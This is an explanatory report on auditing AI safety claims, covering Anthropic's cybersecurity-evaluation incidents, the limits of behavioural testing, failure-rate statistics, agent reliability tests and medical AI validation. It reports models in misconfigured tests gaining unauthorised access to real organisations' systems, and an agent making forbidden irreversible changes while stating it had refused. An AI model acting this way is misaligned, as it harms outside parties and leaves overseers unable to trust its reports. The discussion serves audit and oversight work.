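Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered in 2026 that some of its test environments did not match their description. The tests measured hacking ability by giving a model a fictional scenario and asking it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

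Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it was using. An auditor who read the prompt would have learned what the testers intended but been wrong about the network. Interviews would probably not have helped, since neither company knew the connection was open. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine would have exposed the problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped.

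The earliest known incident took place in January. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and found three incidents in the records of 141,006 test runs. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident among these runs in August, while assembling records to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

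The prompt misled people because it contained an assumption about the network that nobody had checked. The run records corrected the mistake by showing what the models had actually done. Without those records, Anthropic might not have found out, because the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the company's testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). A wrong setting can make a claim false, but not an instruction. The instruction doesn't block access, though, so the partners also have to check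 the connection.

### Seth and Sankarapu's "audit gap"

It is easy to check whether a machine can reach the internet by trying to connect. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that neither paperwork nor ordinary testing can verify some other safety claims.

They drew up an inventory of 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, California's SB-53 and Singapore's AI Verify. For each one they extracted four things:

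- what it explicitly asks developers to document, test or produce
- what would have to be true of the model for that to be possible
- which evidence it accepts
- how much access to the model that evidence assumes

The lowest level on the scale of access is questioning the model and reading its answers. The next levels are documents about the model, partial access to its internals, and full access to its weights and training. The highest is privileged access by the state. The "audit gap" is the difference between the access that the accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can currently get. An instrument is rated green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if evaluators do not have the necessary access at any scale.

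The inventory has 3 red entries, 16 amber and one without a code. Singapore's AI Verify is the only entry that is even partly green. Seth and Sankarapu attribute this to its narrow focus on properties that testers can measure, such as bias and robustness against specified inputs.

A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may well be true. For example, suppose a hospital cites its policy against unsigned orders as proof that no unsigned order can go out. Even if none ever has, the claim is fragile, because a policy that forbids unsigned orders does not show that the system prevents them.

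For an auditor, the most useful part of the paper is its division of claims by the evidence they need. Behavioural tests can be enough to bound bias or robustness, or to show that a model *has* some capability. They are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that conceals such a trait during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. For these claims, Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model, such as probes of its internal activity.

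This division is convincing and does not depend on the inventory, which is much weaker. The coding rests on the authors' own judgement, as they acknowledge. They checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the primary text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the others. Both authors work at an AI company, Lexsi Labs. They report that 17 of the 21 entries would still show a gap if the five most debatable amber ones moved towards green. But in that test they did not vary their view of what each text presupposes, which is the most contestable part.

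According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB-53 explicitly requires a transparency report on catastrophic risks and prompt reports of serious incidents, and it accepts developers' own tests and documents as evidence. Outside evaluators can already get roughly that level of access, so the gap, as the paper defines it, should be small. Seth and Sankarapu code the law red because they think a meaningful report would have to establish, among other things, the absence of hidden objectives. They infer that requirement, and it does not appear in their summary of the law's explicit demands. "Demands" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, at least for this law. The main safety rules for healthcare, banking and infrastructure do not demand proof of absence either.

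In an appendix, they concede that many of these instruments may deliberately require an accountable process because absolute verification is unattainable. They still object that the wording of the law promises more than such a process can deliver.

### Why auditors still need the paperwork

An accountable process is valuable partly because other evidence is hard to use without it. Suppose the supplier reports 3 wrong doses in 5,000 drafts. That figure means little unless someone wrote down which version of the model they tested, how they chose the cases and what counted as wrong. With those details, a second team can repeat the test. If the hospital also set its acceptable error rate in writing before the test, it cannot quietly relax the rate afterwards.

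Records also help establish who is responsible. If an update leads to a harmful dose, the approval record shows who accepted the update and on what evidence. Without it, the supplier, the IT department and the ward can each blame the others. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person check the AI's work. Records may also affect behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit.

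These benefits depend on commitments that someone could break. Homewood and colleagues point to a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which the company would comply with whether or not it asked anyone. They suggest naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation and turning broad aims into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". For example, the controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release.

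A company could satisfy every item on a checklist and still have an inaccurate safety case if the monitors missed something or the meetings were perfunctory. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk.

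A reviewer who sees only documents can find gaps in the reasoning and contradictions between stated facts, but also has little chance of discovering a fact that the company left out or, as with the open internet connection, did not know. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's safety argument using only the company's internal report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

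Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much an audit relied on the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the peak of current practice and judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

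## Failure rates estimated from testing

The supplier's 3 wrong doses in 5,000 drafts give an estimated answer to question A, how often a drafted dose is wrong. The estimate is 0.6 per 1,000, which is below a limit of one in 1,000. But a worse assistant could have produced the same count by luck, so the auditor needs to know the highest error rate that would still produce 3 or fewer wrong doses reasonably often.

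### The zero-failure bound

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no failures at all. Suppose each drafted dose has the same probability p of being wrong, whatever happened with the others. One draft is then right with probability 1 − p, and n drafts in a row are all right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An assistant that errs once in 1,000 drafts would get through 500 of them without a mistake 61 percent of the time, so 500 clean drafts are weak evidence that it errs less often than that. The usual convention is to ask for enough drafts to push this chance down to 5 percent:

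(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and the denominator is close to −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 drafts. If all of them are right, the auditor can claim with 95 percent confidence that the assistant is wrong less than once in 1,000 drafts.

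If the test is to tolerate one wrong dose, it has to be longer. The equation must now include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> + np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> = 0.05

For one in 1,000, n rises to about 4,740. Each further failure adds roughly another 1,500 drafts.

| Wrong doses allowed | Drafts needed to support "less than 1 in 1,000" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
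|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% |

The supplier's test does not support the claim, because it found three wrong doses in only 5,000 drafts. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.55 wrong doses per 1,000 drafts, or about three a day in a hospital with 2,000 orders a day.

Suppliers dislike such tests because a system well within the limit can still be likely to fail. As the last column shows, an assistant with half the permitted failure rate would fail the version that allows no failures more than three-quarters of the time.

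The hospital has to choose its row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean drafts, finds one error, and then extends the test to 4,740 drafts. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no errors in 2,995 drafts or one in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. If the supplier fixes the error instead, the hospital has a different assistant and must restart the count at zero.

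The assistant produces 2,995 drafts in a day and a half, but checking whether each one is right takes longer. If a pharmacist needs three minutes per draft, the clean-sheet test takes about 150 hours. Testing against a limit of one in 100,000 would take 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of one pharmacist's work.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, a set of 520 test prompts, is large enough to be informative about common failures. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 200 prompts is nearly 14 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that does so once in 100. But a model that fails once in 2,000 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all as one that fails once in 1,000. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for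 frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### One failure per billion hours

By the rule of three, demonstrating aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand machines running in parallel. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, whose strictest targets come close to this level, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

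The limit itself is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They then examined two ways engineers had hoped to avoid so much testing.

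One way to estimate a program's failure rate is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Returns diminish because frequent bugs show up early and leave many rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

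The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Testing could also miss this dependence. If shared failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, and an engineer who then assumes independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

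Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failure. They would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more.

Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that handles one input a day, but can be tested ten times a second, would need little more than a year of testing to reach their target. They thought few real-time systems were like this. Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. That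 leaves doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

Carmakers have a strong incentive to reduce the road testing of driver assistance and automated driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to do this. Several looked promising, but all had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

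### How much earlier evidence can help

One objection is that testers always know something about a system beforehand. Its developers may have checked parts of it mathematically, run simulations or built similar systems.

The zero-failure bound can't take such evidence into account, because its "95 percent confidence" means only that an assistant whose failure rate exceeds the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. Bayesian statistics instead starts with a degree of belief that the assistant meets the limit and updates it using the test results. However, someone who specifies a complete set of beliefs may include some that have no basis, and if the test produces no failures, those beliefs can determine the answer.

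*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 80 percent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000", and the method finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs compatible with that statement.

Suppose the hospital's limit is one in 1,000. In the worst case, the 80 percent sits exactly at one in 10,000, and the other 20 percent sits just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable assistant has the best chance of looking clean. After n clean drafts, the odds that the assistant meets the limit are

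(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9999 / 0.999)<sup>n</sup>

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent, after about 1,730 drafts. That is well below the 2,995 needed with no prior belief, although the two 95 percent figures mean different things. An assessor who starts 90 percent sure needs about 830 drafts. One who starts 50 percent sure needs about 3,270, more than with no prior belief, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about anything the assessor has not specified.

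Earlier evidence reduces the required testing by much the same fraction at every scale. If the limit is one failure per billion hours and the assessor is 80 percent sure that the rate is ten times lower than that, the requirement falls from 3 billion failure-free hours to about 1.7 billion. At 94 percent confidence, it is still more than 200 million hours, or 24,000 years. The earlier evidence therefore has to establish nearly the whole claim by itself, much as Littlewood and Strigini had warned. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain impractical to verify.

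Prior evidence is therefore most useful for moderate targets, and when a simple part of the system performs the safety function. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop might avoid machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means and look up how often similarly verified systems later proved faulty. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, simply barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it was. Designers therefore had to build plants that did not depend on more reliable software.

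### Conformal prediction

The bounds above describe the assistant as a whole. A clinician looking at one draft may want to know how far off that particular dose could be. Conformal prediction puts a range around each output, in four steps:

1. The hospital collects calibration cases that the model did not see in training, say 999 past orders for which a panel of pharmacists has settled the correct dose.
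2. It scores each case by the gap between the drafted and the correct dose, as a percentage of the drafted dose.
3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest. Suppose this is 12 percent.
4. For each new patient, the screen shows the drafted dose with a range of 12 percent either side.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the range will contain the correct dose with a probability of at least 90 percent, because the patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order and 900 of those places are within the threshold. In general, with n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

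Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good. A poor model simply gets wide ranges.

However, the 90 percent is an average over patients. Suppose 95 percent of orders are for adults and 5 percent for children. If the ranges contain the correct dose for 94 percent of adults and only 14 percent of children, the overall figure is still 90 percent. The hospital can fix this by calibrating separately for children, provided it has enough children's orders. It cannot do the same for an individual patient, who has no calibration group of their own. Without further assumptions about how doses vary between patients, no method can guarantee 90 percent for every individual and still keep the ranges narrow enough to be useful. The guarantee also does not apply to a subset that someone selects afterwards, such as the drafts that clinicians chose not to check.

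The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected. For an average miss rate of one in 1,000, the method needs only 999 cases, with the largest score as the threshold, but about 37 percent of such sets would give a true miss rate worse than one in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident that its own set is not one of these, the hospital needs (0.999)<sup>n</sup> to be no more than 0.05, where n is the number of cases, which again requires 2,995 cases.

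Free text has no natural margin of error such as "12 percent either side", so *SAFER* (2025) has a language model generate several candidate answers to each question and counts the calibration questions for which no candidate was acceptable. An exact confidence bound on this miss rate, related to the zero-failure bound, then determines how many candidates the model should generate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many times a model can answer a given prompt before an unsafe answer appears, which is closer to a safety limit. Very rare answers are a problem here too, since ten samples will almost never include an answer with a probability of one in a million.

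### What these methods take for granted

All these calculations assume independent trials, a representative sample, an unchanged system and a reliable way to score failure. An auditor can check each assumption to some extent, but nothing in the formulas' output shows when one is false.

If the hospital's 2,995 drafts come from 30 patients with about 100 orders each, and the assistant's mistakes come from misreading particular records, the test is worth closer to 30 independent trials than to 2,995. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier results in which even slight departures from independence had a large effect on the conclusions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a worst case in which assessors cannot rule out that a long clean record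 comes from tests that resemble one another. Further clean tests do not raise their confidence until they have other evidence against that explanation.

A test sample is representative if its cases occur in the same proportions as in use. Distribution shift makes samples unrepresentative in hospitals, and an attacker can do so deliberately. Results from an old setting keep some value in a new one, but even a large number of them may add little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles in which the assessor has 200 failure-free scenarios from the new setting and fairly good reason to think it no more dangerous than the old one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence only from 84 to 90 percent, and the gain levels off as more are added.

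Estimating a failure rate from testing assumes that the system stays unchanged, but AI suppliers update their models often. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit. In their view, testing can give confidence in a repaired program only if the program runs for a long time without a failure.

Scoring errors directly affect the failure limit that a test can support. If the pharmacists notice only half of the wrong doses, finding none in 2,995 drafts supports a limit of one in 500 rather than one in 1,000. The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records a failure but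 not its kind, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### RoMA and gRoMA

The certification scheme that Levy and Perl propose relies on RoMA, a tool meant to estimate how often rare failures occur without having to observe them. It starts with one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many copies of that input with small random changes and runs each through the network. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.

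Even if all these scores are safely low, RoMA can estimate the rate at which scores would exceed the safe limit. It checks whether the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they do not. If the fit is then good enough, it calculates the rate from the curve. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from a general formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

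Estimating a failure rate by counting requires observing failures or completing a very long run without any. Fitting a bell curve to ordinary scores avoids this by extrapolating beyond the sampled range. But two curves can agree closely in the middle and differ enormously in the far tail, where the rare failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could also miss a narrow region of catastrophic inputs.

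In validation tests on small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true value and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the test for normality, and in those cases the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, with one at 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61 percent. But this accuracy was at failure rates of about 5 percent, so it is hardly evidence that the method works at one in a billion.

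Levy and Perl nevertheless choose a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour for their case study, an automatic braking system. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance but do not give the figure. At 99 percent confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 quintillion images, each with its own set of altered copies. The plain zero-failure bound would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The real requirement would be even stricter, because the target is per hour while the test is per image, and a camera produces thousands of images an hour.

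RoMA could be useful for more modest limits on image classifiers and sensors. It starts from inputs that the network already gets right and measures how often small disturbances make those answers wrong. Because it leaves out inputs that the network already gets wrong, it would not answer question A even if the bell curve fitted perfectly.

### One task, many runs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass a safety test once and fail it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under varied random settings. A single response matched the model's majority behaviour for 92.5 percent of prompts, so testing each prompt once would misclassify the other 7.5 percent. Majority behaviour is itself a lenient standard, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 19 times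 and complies once still counts as safe.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in agents that take actions. The test suite, AgentRelBench, gives an agent 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems. In one task, the agent must wait for a board's approval before making an irreversible change. The software resets the database before each run, compares its contents before and after, and counts any unauthorised, irreversible change as damage, without using a language model for scoring.

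Across 2,128 runs of nine models, every model family did some damage, but no combination of model and task did damage on every run. The highest rate was 12 runs in 16. An auditor who ran each task once would therefore often see a clean result from an agent that sometimes does damage:

| Models | Damaging model–task pairs | Chance that one run looks clean | Standing of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
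| Development | 13 | 80% | Main result, on models used to calibrate the tasks |
| Held back until the final test | 5 | 57.5% | Underpowered; the plan required at least 8 pairs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 84% | Exploratory |

The 57.5 percent gives each pair equal weight. If pairs count in proportion to the damage they did, it falls to 49.4 percent, and Khurdi had not clearly specified beforehand which version to use. None of these figures is an estimate for agents in general, because Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage fairly often but not always. It is also uncertain how rare always-failing tasks are. With none among the five held-back pairs, they could still make up as much as 45 percent of such pairs. (The rule of three would give 60 percent, but it is a poor approximation for such small samples.)

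Khurdi concludes that audits before deployment cannot certify an agent that takes actions. The data support this for audits that run each task once. Repeated runs can still bound the failure rate, and the zero-failure formula predicts how many are needed. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor needs 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5 percent. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs on that task, the auditor would need 2,995 runs without damage.

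The auditor would also have to check everything the agent changed. On the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, so anyone who read only its replies would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The simulated system's own checker marked 18 of the 20 damaging runs by the held-back models on this task as successes. It checked only whether the incident had reopened and whether the change's status had moved, but these agents had altered other fields.

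## Clinical trials, back-tests and monitoring in use

Laboratory tests use chosen or simulated cases, while a clinical trial tests the system on patients as they arrive, with the staff and equipment of an ordinary clinic. Accuracy is often lower in the trial than in the laboratory, but closer to what a hospital can expect.

### The retinopathy trial

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy) and eventually cause blindness. The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 test of the program at ten US primary care practices, on 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

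Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote without seeing the program's answer. The program's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

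The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients:

| Expert readers' grade | Program reported disease | Program reported no disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198) | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild disease (621) | 65 | 556 |

The program's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 87.2 percent, and its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears, was 90.7 percent. Both figures are statistically adjusted, partly because the trial had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients.

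Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity exceeded the preset "superiority endpoints" of 85 and 82.5 percent. The estimates did, but the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true value could be below 85. The trial formally tested the program against lower thresholds, 75 percent for sensitivity and 77.5 percent for specificity, and it clearly passed both. The program also detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, though by the zero-failure formula that result is compatible with missing up to 17 percent of such patients.

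Of the 81 patients missing from the analysis, 8 did not complete the procedures, 40 had no expert grade, and 33 had images too poor for the program to analyze. If the program had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

In the laboratory, an almost identical version had reached 97 percent, but that figure measured how well the program reads a photograph, because the experts who set the correct answers had looked at the same pictures as the program. In the trial, the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program did. The trial therefore measured how well the program finds disease in a patient, including disease it could miss because it lay outside the pictures.

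In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the authorisation covered only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one model of camera. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings give further chances to find it. IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 cases, a rate that would be much harder to accept in a test that patients take only once.

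IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026). The company paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of this version at eight practices in 2023; the company did not rely on the 2017 results.

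### The sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that alerts staff to patients at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there.

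Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, according to NHLBI, a US government health research institute. The model's sensitivity was therefore 33 percent, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations. Choosing 18 percent at random would have caught about 18 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

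A common measure of such a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In other outside evaluations, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

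Epic had used 405,000 patient encounters to build and validate its sepsis model, so a small sample does not explain why the model was less accurate than claimed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He objects to how it defined sepsis, which he says relied on billing codes alone, and to how it determined when sepsis began. The timing matters because a correct alert is of little use if a doctor has already started treatment.

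### The second version in use

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals can train it further on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters after the new model went live at four health systems, all of which trained it this way. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

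| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, so a hospital cannot copy another hospital's settings and expect the same results.

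The last column reflects the model's unreliable scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. On Epic's advice, the study ignored those scores and excluded patients who already had sepsis by the end of that hour. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

Wong and colleagues also had to infer who had sepsis from what clinicians did. A case counted only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the study left out untreated sepsis. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which eases this concern but does not remove it, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The study was not designed to test whether the new model saved lives.

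By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How an update weakens earlier evidence

The FDA reviewed version 2.0.0 of IDx-DR in 2018. Version 2.3 is on the market, according to AccessGUDID's *IDx-DR*, an entry in the US device register. The 2017 trial's results apply to version 2.3 only to the extent that the two versions behave similarly.

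Retraining can change many weights at once, so a network that improves on average may start to fail on cases it used to get right. If an updated program detects 178 of the trial's 198 diseased patients instead of 173, it might have detected five new patients and missed none that the old version caught, or detected 20 new patients and missed 15 that the old version caught. If those 15 include the patients closest to blindness, the update has done harm despite the better score.

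A maker can limit this uncertainty by running both versions on the same new patients, even before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. If the versions agree on 99 percent of patients, their overall error rates differ by at most one percentage point. But if all the disagreements are among patients with the disease, sensitivity could have fallen by about four points in a group like the trial's, where 24 percent had it. The uncertainty also accumulates, so after ten such updates the overall error rate could be ten points away from the one the trial measured.

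Evidence can age without any update too, because patients, cameras and clinical habits change around the software.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA's device rules are designed for products that stay largely the same after review, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Under a 2022 law, a maker can instead ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, as part of its application for the device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), divides such a plan into a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition explains the same parts in detail with invented examples, such as software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

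The maker lists each planned change in the description of modifications. The alarm's maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a stated margin of the original. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The maker also has to say how often it expects to make updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

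The modification protocol has four components:

1. **Data management** covers how the maker will collect new cases and keep test cases separate from those used in training.
2. **Retraining** covers which parts of the software may change and what triggers the work, for example a drift in the incoming data.
3. **Performance evaluation** sets the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. If a change fails for a reason the maker cannot resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.
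4. **Update procedures** cover how users will learn of a change, how the maker will monitor the device afterwards and, where relevant, when it will return to an older version.

The evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Suppose the alarm starts with a sensitivity of 90 percent and each update may lose up to two percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates could reduce sensitivity to 80 percent without failing a test. Comparing each version with the original as well would keep sensitivity from falling below 88 percent.

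In the impact assessment, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change relative to the unmodified device and explains how the protocol's tests address the risks. The maker also considers the changes together. Reducing false alarms and supporting a new brand of sensor might each be harmless alone, but a less sensitive alarm could miss a problem when the new sensor's signal is noisy.

The FDA's examples show when a maker with a plan still needs a new submission. In one, the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the original could not. The maker needs a new submission to add this to the device's stated uses because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allowed, but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol,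 so it also needs a new submission.

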